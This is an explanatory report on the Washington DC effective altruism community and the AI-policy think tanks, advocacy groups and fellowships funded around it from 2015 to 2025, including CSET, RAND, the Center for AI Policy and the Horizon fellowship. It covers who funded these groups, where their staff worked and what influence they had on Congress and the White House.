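# The Washington DC effective altruism community and its turn to AI policy, 2015 to 2025

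## What was the Washington effective altruism group, and how far did it turn to AI?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how money and careers can do the most good. Its local group in Washington, EA DC, began in 2015 as a volunteer group and has had paid staff since 2021. Over the decade after 2015, several think tanks, fellowships and advocacy groups with ties to the movement became prominent in US policy on artificial intelligence (AI) and biosecurity. EA DC does not run those organisations. Many people in Washington hold effective altruist views without belonging to the group or working for anything connected with it.

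Andy Masley, who became EA DC's director, writes in *What is effective altruism?* that the movement first focused on finding the charities that save the most lives per dollar and later widened to choosing careers. He lists three areas on which effective altruists have settled: global health and development, animal welfare, and threats to humanity's survival. The movement rests on a claim that ways of doing good differ in effectiveness far more than most people assume. In an introduction that EA DC republishes, 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice based on effective altruism, says it thinks some approaches are 1,000% or even 10,000% better than others. If that is right, the choice of cause can matter more than how hard someone works on it.

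The case for ranking extinction above malaria usually starts with a thought experiment from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, which a student retells in The Williams Record's *How best to do good?*. One nuclear war kills 99% of humanity and another kills everyone. The student argues that the second war is far worse, though the death tolls differ by only one percentage point, because it also rules out every future person who might have lived a good life. Someone who accepts this, and who thinks that advanced AI or an engineered pandemic could do harm on that scale, has a reason to put such risks first even if the chance of disaster is small. Many effective altruists don't go that far. In a 2019 survey that 80,000 Hours cites, 22% of respondents thought global poverty should be a top priority and 11% chose risks from advanced AI.

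Most of the movement's large grants come from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, its highest total so far, according to its entry in the *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026). EA DC's funding comes through the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports local groups around the world.

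### From regulatory comments to a paid staff

Washington's effective altruists were doing policy work unrelated to AI before EA DC's official starting date. In fall 2014, the Effective Altruism Society of DC and a sister group at the University of Maryland began commenting on rules proposed by the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency, as Effective Altruism Policy Analytics recounted the next year. US agencies publish draft regulations and invite the public to respond, and the organisers understood that an agency had to answer every comment. They thought that sending an independent cost-benefit analysis to an official who already wanted a better rule could do a lot of good with few resources.

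The experiment became a full-time project on June 1, 2015, under Matthew Gentzel and Emma Atlas, with help from Richard Bruns, an economist at the Food and Drug Administration. Its donors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the programmer Ben Kuhn, who covered a third of the summer's budget. Kuhn wanted the movement to build policy expertise independently of Open Philanthropy. He also worried that the team would finish the summer without knowing whether its comments had accomplished anything.

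Effective Altruism Policy Analytics' *End of Project Write-Up* covers 15 weeks of work. The team had the most hope for its comment on a $7.7 million federal housing programme for Native Americans, where it thought simpler building requirements and better priorities could roughly double the benefit per dollar. But finding suitable rules took much of the time, and the team dropped more than ten comments it had started. Others had already done plenty of research on expensive regulations, while obscure ones called for specialists the team didn't have. The team expected agencies to take 6 to 18 months to reply. When it wrote up the project, it had received one response, to a comment that predated the full-time work.

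Few records survive from the next few years. EA DC dates its volunteer group to 2015, but Masley remembers the local community as "pretty silent until around 2020". In January 2017, Washington readers of LessWrong, a web forum about rationality, met on a Sunday afternoon to discuss the basics of effective altruism, according to the notice *Meetup : Washington, D.C.: Intro to Effective Altruism*. LessWrong was a natural host, since nearly a third of the effective altruists in the movement's 2014 survey had first heard of effective altruism there. AI appears in a later notice, from mid-2019 at the earliest, for an EA DC gathering at a casual restaurant. The guest was Niel Bowerman, an AI policy specialist at 80,000 Hours.

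So the group was barely active when the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that works on AI policy, opened in 2019, and the center did not come out of a well-staffed local group.

According to Masley, one organiser brought a lot of people together around 2020. Masley started going to events, then volunteered to run them, and eventually took a job as director, first part-time and then full-time. CEA paid for a part-time organiser in 2021 and for full-time organisers in 2022, and the group incorporated as a nonprofit late that year.

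### Introductions, and the argument for policy careers

EA DC mainly introduces people to each other. Newcomers and visitors fill in a form, and the organisers match them with members who work on the same cause or in the same part of government. Members talk on a Slack channel and meet monthly by cause. In January 2025 EA DC also offered to help visitors find a desk or a spare room. Its 2025 tax return, reproduced by Siviq, a nonprofit database, lists 57 public events, 1,281 newsletter recipients and more than 300 one-to-one advising calls. The newsletter count overstates membership, and the calls probably give a better idea of the group's work.

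EA DC puts so much effort into introductions because, it says, small groups of people in different parts of the government often hold the knowledge about policy, so a newcomer can learn a good deal from a 15-minute meeting. The group notes that Washington is full of networks like this, and repeats a comparison to the city's Canadians, who help other Canadians get ahead.

In *Selfish Reasons to Move to DC*, posted in September 2022, an anonymous member made a short case for taking a government job: the US government has a great deal of money and power, and people can reach influential positions surprisingly fast. The member wrote that others were put off by long hours, terrible pay, worse bureaucracy, and policy wins that are "big but rare", and answered these doubts mainly by praising the city and its effective altruists, and by noting that lobbying and think-tank jobs pay better. But some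 readers who had lived there described cynical and burnt-out colleagues, meetings that felt transactional, and friends who left after a couple of years.

The rarity of successes matters more to the argument than pay or humidity. If a career in policy is worthwhile because of one or two large successes, most people who choose it will have little to show for it, and they may not be able to tell whether they contributed to those successes. The 2015 project had this problem after a single summer. Nobody in the 2022 discussion offered a way to measure individual contributions, so the case for policy careers rested on the size of the government and a judgement about how much one well-placed person can change.

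Masley and Kyle Lucchese explain in *An EA's Guide to Washington DC*, written when Lucchese was co-director, that many in the community are less public about their connection to EA, most commonly because professionals hesitate to associate with any big belief system that might be unpopular at work. This makes the community hard to count. They also found fewer "all EA all the time" people than in the San Francisco Bay Area, and most members work outside EA organisations.

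### What the surveys can show

The main numbers come from the movement's surveys of itself. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, found that 12 of its 813 self-described effective altruists lived in Washington in May 2014. That was 1.5% of the sample, or 2% of those who named a city, enough for the analysts to remark that the place "may have flown under the radar". In 2019 the count was 43, which was 1.7% of the sample, or 2.3% of those who named a city. In Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024* the share had reached 3.8%, behind London (6.7%) and the Bay Area (5.7%) and just ahead of New York (3.3%). Washington's respondents were also unusually committed, with 51% putting themselves in the top tier of engagement, compared with 24% for the United States as a whole.

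The rise was uneven. Elsey and Moss mention a spike in 2015, without giving a figure or a cause, followed by a climb that they think may reflect an interest in policy work. They also warn against reading such changes as growth, because an enthusiastic local organiser can get many more people to fill in the survey. This warning applies to Washington, where the volunteers organised in the year of the spike, and the group gained paid staff between the 2019 and 2024 surveys whose job included staying in touch with everyone. A city's share can also rise because people elsewhere respond less, as they have in the Bay Area in recent surveys. The share could also be understated, because people who keep their affiliation quiet at work may be less inclined to answer.

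A real increase still seems more likely than not, given the new staff, the events and the doubled share. But the figures cover Washington residents who answer EA surveys. They don't measure EA DC's membership, since only 21.9% of US respondents in 2024 belonged to any local group.

They also don't show what those people work on. The best evidence is Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, in which Washington had a higher share of respondents in government, think tanks and lobbying than any other major EA city. The same survey found that Washington's respondents rated global poverty higher as a cause than Oxford's did. In 2020, the community's shift into policy is therefore much easier to see than any shift to AI.

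### The causes that stayed

AI was also one subject among several on EA DC's calendar. When Masley and Lucchese wrote their guide, the group had meetups for AI, animal welfare, biosecurity, global health and development, and international security. By January 2025 it listed six monthly meetups. It had added climate change and democracy preservation, and no longer listed one on international security. The group takes no official position on which cause matters most. Its members "differ radically" on the question, according to *Effective Giving*, EA DC's page of advice for donors.

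The group's calendar may not reflect the priorities of its most active members. Masley, who ran the group, responded to the charge that EA is secretly all about AI by conceding that AI is generally the main concern of the most active people in the movement. But Masley added that the community as a whole spends much more on global health, and that only 14% of active members named AI as their top cause in a 2020 survey. Both points could also be true of Washington, where most of the more active members work in some kind of policy. Masley personally gives AI a lower chance of causing an existential catastrophe than many effective altruists do, worries more about nuclear war, and divides donations between global health and animal charities.

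The group's budget was also small. Revenue for 2023 was $206,982, according to Cause IQ, another database of nonprofit filings. The 2025 return that Siviq reproduces shows revenue of $239,088 and spending of $255,294, most of it on pay for two employees, Masley and the head of community, Arthur Wright. The group ended the year with $78,891, enough for less than four months at that rate of spending. EA DC reported no lobbying and made no grants. One of its five board members, Virginia Blanton, is director of operations at the AI company Anthropic, which ties the group to the industry, though the return lists each board member as working only about six minutes a week.

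### Conferences, and the group in 2026

Washington hosted its first EA conference in September 2022, when CEA held an EA Global, part of the movement's main conference series, at the Ronald Reagan Building. Each of that year's three EA Global events drew about 1,300 to 1,500 people, according to CEA's *EA Global in 2022 and plans for 2023*. CEA then cut its spending and moved the East Coast event to Boston for 2023. A CEA staff member raised the idea of a more professional Washington conference for mid-career people, with everyone in a suit and tie, but did not expect to organise it soon.

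*Building sustainable momentum*, from EA DC's funder CEA, reports that engagement with CEA's programmes rose by 20–25% in 2025, after declines in 2023 and 2024, but it gives no separate figure for Washington. The political setting was less friendly. In *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, one effective altruist accused President Trump and the White House AI adviser David Sacks of campaigning to portray the movement as treasonous.

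EAGxDC, a regional conference, was scheduled for 2–3 May 2026 at the Marriott Marquis. *EAGx and Summit events are coming up* described it as intended for people already engaged with EA or doing related professional work. The *EAGxDC 2026* listing included planned sessions on AI governance, global health, public policy and biosecurity.

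## Which policy organisations grew up around the group, and who paid for them?

None of the grants and gifts that paid for the policy organisations described here passed through the local group, EA DC. EA DC took in about $239,000 in 2025. In 2019, Open Philanthropy committed roughly 230 times as much to a single think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

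### A think tank for the security establishment

The January 2019 grant gave CSET $55 million over five years. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that it expected more demands for government action if AI research kept up its pace, and that the effects of such action would depend on details nobody could yet foresee. It wanted officials to have good advice when deciding how to act.

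The security focus came from a worry about accidents. Open Philanthropy agreed with Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, that US national security officials often focused too much on technological superiority. A country can lead in AI and still suffer an accident, or end up in an arms race in which each side is tempted to strike first. An organisation hoping to persuade defence and intelligence officials of this needed staff they would take seriously. Jason Matheny, the founding director, had run the intelligence agencies' research organisation, and William Hannas, the lead analyst, had followed Chinese science and technology for the Central Intelligence Agency. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy.

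Open Philanthropy also wrote that people understood advanced AI so poorly that useful advice might not be possible yet. It worried that CSET could draw attention to AI and bring on heavy regulation too early, which might do harm. (Four years later, critics would accuse Open Philanthropy of helping to push for licensing.) It also said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. Open Philanthropy gave CSET more money after Matheny went to the Biden White House in 2021 and Dewey Murdick took over.

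In 2021 CSET announced $42 million in additional funding, which brought its total for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million. By then it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports. Open Philanthropy lists a slightly larger increase for that year, with $8 million in January and $38.92 million in August, for a total of $101.92 million since CSET's founding.

CSET also thanked the Hewlett Foundation, the Public Interest Technology University Network and Georgetown, but did not say how much each gave, so Open Philanthropy's share can be estimated well but not calculated exactly. If Open Philanthropy gave $101.92 million, its share was at least 90% unless the other funders together gave more than $11 million. By CSET's own figures, the share is at most 97%, since the first grant and the increase total $97 million and overall funding was more than $100 million.

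Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) described CSET as funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy. Tessa Baker, CSET's spokesperson, replied that the center kept "complete and independent discretion over the research projects we conduct" and over its recommendations. Murdick had earlier argued that long-term funding helps researchers choose important topics because they aren't tied to short-term deliverables. That is plausible for the choice of projects, but a center that gets at least nine-tenths of its money from one donor still has reason to care what that donor thinks when the grant runs out.

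### Money for RAND and the Center for a New American Security

Matheny later became president of the RAND Corporation, a much older research institution. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at his discretion, which went to a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy said it made the gift partly because Matheny's earlier work had impressed it. According to Politico, it gave RAND another $10 million for biosecurity in May, also to spend at Matheny's discretion. Open Philanthropy lists a $14 million biosecurity gift to RAND, which may be the same gift, later increased, or a separate one.

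Open Philanthropy later gave more for AI work, with grants of $10.5 million in October 2023, $2.5 million in 2024 and $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. It gave a further $2.5 million in May 2025, partly for a new center on China, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. (Good Ventures is the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz fund most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends.) These four grants and the first gift total $27 million.

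The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, started with much less money. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects* records a grant of $116,744 in October 2020 for work by the researcher Paul Scharre. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* records a July 2022 grant of about $5.15 million over three years, and Good Ventures lists a further $8.3 million over another three years.

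RAND and CNAS depended less on Open Philanthropy than CSET did, because both already existed and had other funders. RAND's spokesperson told Politico that strict guidelines keep any funder from influencing its analysis, and CNAS said that it takes no institutional positions on policy. Neither answer fully addresses the more ordinary concern that a funder can change what a think tank works on without changing its conclusions. A five-million-dollar grant for AI governance pays for more staff to work on the subject, and Open Philanthropy made the grant to expand that work.

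### The new groups of 2023

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made AI a major subject in Congress, and new organisations soon appeared. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) linked most of them to effective altruism, but their money came from different sources. Of the five groups below, only the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Center for AI Safety are known to have had Open Philanthropy funding in 2023.

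The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) grew out of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that also surveys the movement. According to Rethink Priorities, its co-founder and former co-chief executive, Peter Wildeford, became the institute's chief advisory executive. IAPS began publishing in September 2023. Open Philanthropy had given Rethink Priorities $2.7 million in 2022 to study AI governance, and in 2024 it supported the institute by name, with $2.9 million in January and $828,049 in April. *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* described the institute's mission as reducing the risks of advanced AI through research and by training people for the field. IAPS takes no money from for-profit organisations.

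Two other founders had been student organisers in the movement. One was Daniel Colson, who started the AI Policy Institute in August 2023 and had once co-directed a project to set up an effective altruism group at every college. By October 2023, Colson was keeping a distance from the movement. The institute published polls, which news outlets picked up quickly, and concentrated on the danger of AI systems far more powerful than GPT-4. Its first funding came from anonymous donors in technology and finance, so outsiders can't check whether any also gave to EA causes.

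Eric Gastfriend, who had co-founded Harvard's effective altruism group and ran a telehealth company for addiction treatment, started Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). According to a job listing, ARI planned to become "one of the major players influencing AI policy". Gastfriend told Matsakis that he was paying for all of it himself. Good Ventures later made a significant contribution on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, so ARI counts as independent of Open Philanthropy only in its first months.

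The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was the most openly alarmed of the five. Four volunteers with no political experience launched it in June 2023, with Thomas Larsen as chief executive. CAIP said in its launch announcement that governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years, and that it would tell policymakers plainly that extinction was the reason. Its first money came from private donors and Lightspeed Grants, a fund backed by Jaan Tallinn. Open Philanthropy never funded it.

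The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. It organised the May 2023 letter warning of a "risk of extinction from AI", some months after Open Philanthropy gave it $5.2 million. Its separate lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, does not appear among Open Philanthropy's published grants. Press accounts often blurred these distinctions. Politico's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* named Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants as backers of the two centers jointly, which could suggest that both funders had paid for both.

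### Research, advocacy and lobbying

US law distinguishes lobbying from other policy work. A researcher may compare policies and recommend one, while an advocate tries to win the public or officials over to a cause. Lobbying, in the legal sense, means contacting people in government about particular legislation or official decisions. Organisations whose staff do enough of it must register and report what they spend on it every quarter.

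The organisations also differed in tax status. IAPS works under a 501(c)(3), a type of charity that can offer donors a tax deduction but may do only a limited amount of lobbying and may not endorse candidates. CAIP was a 501(c)(4), which can lobby freely and endorse candidates, but its donors get no deduction.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) and the Center for AI Safety both registered their first lobbyists in late 2023, and each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of that year. Legis1, which compiles federal disclosures, lists a total of $483,720 for CAIP over nine filings, the last for the first quarter of 2025. That figure is best treated as approximate, because Legis1 also lists a larger amount for one of CAIP's lobbyists. CAIP's *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety* puts OpenAI's lobbying spending at $380,000 in 2023 and $1.13 million in 2024.

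These totals leave out most of what such groups do. CAIP reported $77,591 of lobbying for the first quarter of 2025, when it needed about $400,000 a quarter to operate. Reported lobbying was therefore less than a fifth of the budget, even though CAIP's whole purpose was to get a law through Congress. The rest paid for things like panels, research papers, opinion pieces and happy hours for congressional staff. The fraction would be smaller still at a think tank, and a search of lobbying records would miss nearly all of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI policy.

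### Pandemic prevention and the collapse of FTX

The movement's most ambitious lobbying campaign was about pandemics and came before the AI groups. Guarding Against Pandemics began in 2021 under Gabe Bankman-Fried. Its main funder was his brother Sam, whose fortune came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he ran. The American Prospect reported that one of the group's goals was for the United States to be able to design and approve a vaccine within 100 days of spotting an outbreak.

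The group was a 501(c)(4), so it could endorse candidates, and it did. It vetted politicians in both parties, and a separate political action committee, Protect Our Future, then campaigned for some of the Democrats on the group's list, according to NBC News' *Brothers behind Democrats' 'crypto PAC' say they're actually pandemic-focused*. The brothers also sought $30 billion from Congress for pandemic preparedness. The 2021 reconciliation bill included far less, and Senator Joe Manchin then blocked it. By the following year, Puck reporter Theodore Schleifer judged that the effort had "basically failed to date".

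FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Gabe Bankman-Fried stepped down that month, according to InfluenceWatch. The group lost its director and its main source of money at once. The defeat in Congress had come a year earlier, while money was still plentiful, so the collapse can't explain it.

Biosecurity research kept its funding, as the gifts to RAND show, but advocates were harder to find. In 2024 CAIP was the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a bill to spend $5 million on ways for synthetic DNA companies to check who their customers are. Green-Lowe, by then CAIP's executive director, called it "pretty insane" that nobody else had endorsed a fairly uncontroversial bill.

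### Did funders neglect advocacy?

Jason Green-Lowe made a larger complaint in a series of posts in spring 2025, as CAIP ran out of money. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and thought the ratio should be reversed. He argued that researchers had already produced plenty of good proposals, but that few people were turning them into bills or taking them to congressional offices. Grantmakers mostly had research backgrounds and used no written scoring system, so they could easily favour the kind of work they knew.

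A former CAIP researcher estimated that direct advocacy received between 1% and 15% of AI safety funding, and someone familiar with the field's finances gave the researcher a best guess of 2.5%. The range is wide because funders don't publish all their political grants. Even 15% would be a small share, but that would suggest a mistake only if advocacy does more good per dollar than the field's other work.

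Green-Lowe said CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. Three offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their bills, he said, but he could not name them without breaking Washington's norms, and none of the bills passed. CAIP had also written a full model law that would require outside audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block a release if the audit was inadequate. Green-Lowe noted that ARI and IAPS supported more moderate measures, such as funding for voluntary standards. He argued that CAIP was worth having because it would be ready when a disaster made Congress want something stronger, which its record of meetings can neither confirm nor refute.

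In its letter turning CAIP down, Open Philanthropy praised the group's policy thinking and its traction with policymakers. But it doubted CAIP's political skills and judged its lobbying record too weak for the especially high standard it set for 501(c)(4) groups, for which tax rules make donations scarce. It added that several other advocacy groups were doing good work. Open Philanthropy's AI governance team had previously said that it spent most of its money on developing talent and basic knowledge because it was very uncertain which interventions would help. The team had also warned people against guessing why it had declined a grant.

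Open Philanthropy's contribution to ARI suggests that it was willing to pay for some advocacy. Other funders also refused CAIP, including Longview Philanthropy and, in March 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund. The former CAIP researcher conceded that the group had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them. All this suggests that funders refused CAIP partly because of its own weaknesses. Still, they may not have judged it independently, since some told Green-Lowe that they were relying on what third parties had said. He also recalled that in 2024 several donors had written CAIP six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. His complaint about informal decisions is persuasive partly because it also applies to money CAIP received.

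In May 2025 the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had about $150,000 left and needed $1.6 million a year. Its *AI Policy Weekly #77* announced that the group was winding down. Staff spent their last normal week finishing an estimate of what the model law would cost and preparing a podcast episode with Wildeford of IAPS. By June CAIP had stopped operating, though its website and legal entity remained.

IAPS is still running, and its executive director in March 2026 was Jennifer Marron, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, a machine-compiled reference page. The same page lists "allied governments" among the institute's funders, but IAPS says its money comes only from nonprofit philanthropies and individuals, and its own statement is more reliable. Its recent work, described in IAPS's *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, deals largely with controls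 on advanced chips and with foreign access to US computing power through the cloud. The surviving advocacy groups were moving in a similar direction in 2025. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund focused on chip security, while ARI, by then probably the largest of them, covered present harms from AI alongside catastrophic risks.

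## How did specialists get into Congress and federal agencies, and what did they work on?

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, pays technology specialists to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, usually for a year or two. Other specialists with ties to Horizon's funder took jobs in the Biden White House or advised it from RAND.

### The Horizon fellowship, from application to placement

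Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, traced the idea for the fellowship to 2019, when he was recruiting for CSET. He said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that many applicants knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, and that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He had no nonprofit at first, so Open Philanthropy hosted the fellowship for a trial cycle while he ran it.

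In January 2022 Open Philanthropy committed $2,869,940 to the first cohort of 15 fellows. The grant paid for fellows, some of their hosts and the running of the programme before Horizon took over, though press accounts usually call it Horizon's seed money. Ten of the 15 went to think tanks, three to executive agencies and two to Congress. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity.

Open Philanthropy published short biographies of all 15. Three had worked at institutes that study existential or long-term risks, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Others had different interests. Michael Yang, who had researched algorithmic fairness, went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on equity in civic technology. Max Katz, an astrophysicist from the chipmaker NVIDIA, joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich.

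The process has changed little since then. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reposts Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort. Applicants choose Congress, the executive branch or a think tank, though junior fellows can go only to think tanks. They answer written questions, provide references, do interviews and complete a short paid work test. They don't need policy experience. The effective altruism movement's opportunities board also lists the call, as it did for the previous cohort (*2026 Horizon Fellowship*), so Horizon recruits from the movement as well as from universities.

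From January to March, the chosen applicants train part-time and online so they can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works, practise writing memos, and then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field. For the 2023 cohort, Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* described a separate course for Congress, with three weeks of full-time training in Washington run with a partner organisation.

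Matching takes place in April and May. Fellows decide which hosts to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Horizon selects the fellows and can influence whom they meet, but the host decides whether to take them. Under the 2023 rules, anyone who couldn't find a host in time left the programme.

Once the placement starts, Horizon pays the salary and the host directs the work. Most early fellows earned $105,000 a year, and junior fellows earned $70,000. For 2027, the salaries are $130,000 and $78,000, with at least $190,000 for a new senior grade, plus stipends for benefits and professional development. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon didn't want to pay so much that it attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. For a small congressional office, getting a full-time specialist without paying for one is a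 large part of the attraction.

### Who pays Horizon, and what happens to its fellows

Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, which Granted AI, a database of tax filings, lists as general support. The gift was more than four times the $2.66 million that Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. The largest 2024 gifts listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* are $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable. Both manage funds that give money where donors recommend, so the entries don't identify the original donors.

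It is hard to tell how much Horizon still depends on Open Philanthropy, its first funder. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policies.

Horizon's results look very good, but most of the figures come from Horizon or from organisations promoting it. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reported more than 50 placements. It said that every fellow had found a host and that all who finished had stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge's evaluators interviewed several fellows and people who worked in policy, but said it was too early to judge the effect on careers. By July 2026 Horizon said it had more than 100 fellows and alumni, a matching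 rate of "nearly 100%", and over 90% of alumni moving into full-time policy or government roles.

Those rates are high even after the slight fall, but they don't show how many of these people would have gone into policy anyway. Someone who applies for a policy fellowship, completes three months of training and moves to Washington probably already wants a policy career. A comparison with applicants whom Horizon narrowly turned down would be more informative, but Horizon's published figures don't include one.

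### Where the fellows went

By October 2023, fellows were working for several of the senators most involved in AI legislation. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* identified fellows working on AI or biosecurity for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal. Current and former fellows also worked at the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

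Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. The Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes AI research provisions, and the committee later hired the fellow full-time. Heinrich's spokesperson said senior aides always supervised the office's fellow. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the senator's plan for AI licensing. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI that September show at least two fellows in the room, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich.

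Some placements did not involve AI legislation. One fellow helped run the health department's programme of free Covid tests and masks. Others studied equity audits of AI tools, technology infrastructure in Africa and biotechnology research in Russia.

Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, along with placements at the White House and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The split makes it hard to call Horizon partisan, but it doesn't show whether the fellows pushed both parties towards the same concerns.

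Congress also had few specialists of its own. As late as October 2026, no House member appeared to directly employ anyone to work only on AI (Irwin, 2026, *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*). Even a junior specialist can matter a good deal in an office where one aide covers AI alongside several other subjects.

### The rules for borrowed staff

Politico and the Washington Examiner both wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress as well as in agencies, but the law's text gives little support for the part about Congress. It allows a university or qualifying nonprofit to lend an employee to a "federal agency" for up to two years, which can be extended by two more. Title 5 of the U.S. Code defines that term to cover executive agencies, the courts and some legislative bodies, including the Library of Congress and the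 Congressional Budget Office. The definition does not mention congressional committees or the offices of senators and representatives. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal workforce, may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but it is not obvious that a senator's office would count as one.

An agency that wants to borrow someone from a nonprofit first has to certify the nonprofit. By law, one of the nonprofit's main functions must be providing advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. It must also supply documents including its bylaws and proof of nonprofit status, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The agency may pay all, part or none of the cost, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and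 Placement*.

Central oversight is weak. Since 1997, agencies have certified nonprofits themselves and have not had to send their agreements to OPM. Congress's audit office, GAO, found that OPM did not know how often agencies used the programme. Outsiders therefore can't look up how many AI specialists entered the government this way or who paid them.

Each chamber's ethics rules cover congressional fellows. The House Ethics Committee allows outside organisations to sponsor fellows if this gives no undue advantage to special interests. Offices should not give fellows duties that directly or indirectly benefit their sponsors. Fellows whom the House does not pay are not House employees, but the committee recommends that offices hold them to House rules.

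The Senate asks for more paperwork. According to the Senate Ethics Committee (2021), a fellowship must mainly serve the fellow's education, and the supervising senator judges whether it does. Fellows who will work full-time for more than 90 days agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. Their supervisors report outside pay when the fellows arrive, every quarter and when they leave.

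Offices often ignored these requirements in the years before Horizon. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that also sponsors congressional fellows, checked Senate forms against a list of 230 placements from 2008 to 2018 by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. POGO reported in *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* that only 30% of those fellows had filed both required forms. The House required no public disclosure. Even a correctly completed Senate form names only the immediate sponsor, so a Horizon fellow could list Horizon and leave out the foundations behind it.

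### Buchanan and Matheny

Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, went to the White House on an IPA assignment. Jason Matheny, who had left CSET for the Biden White House by March 2021, brought Buchanan in to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which drew on records released under the Freedom of Information Act.

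Taxpayers thus paid for Buchanan's time in the White House, although Open Philanthropy had been CSET's main funder. In a Horizon fellowship, by contrast, a nonprofit pays for work that a public office directs. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

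Matheny held senior posts at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy until June 2022, and later became head of RAND. In September 2023 he joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body that oversees Anthropic. He also sat on Horizon's advisory board at one point. Jeff Alstott, who had worked alongside Matheny on technology policy in the White House, became a senior information scientist at RAND. By autumn 2023, both were advising the White House from outside.

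To judge what these specialists changed, it helps to distinguish between having a job in the right office, giving advice, and writing the policy. A list of placements is enough to show that someone had the job, but showing that they wrote the policy takes much better evidence, such as a draft or an account from someone who was there.

### RAND and the AI executive order

President Biden signed the AI executive order on October 30, 2023. Section 4 directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop safety standards and required companies building the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. Shortly before the signing, Matheny told a RAND meeting that its analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action the White House was about to take.

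That December, Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for the order, especially for section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Both accounts appear in a letter from Senator Ted Cruz to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). The accounts agree that RAND advised the White House on the order but differ on how much of it RAND wrote. Without the drafts, an outsider can't tell how much of RAND's wording survived.

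Cruz also said that the order contained all six policy recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on September 19. He cited both documents but did not list the recommendations or match them to particular clauses. Even a perfect match would be limited evidence that the White House took up Alstott's ideas. The hearing took place less than six weeks before the signing, when the order was probably well under way, so Alstott may have recommended to senators what he already knew the White House was considering.

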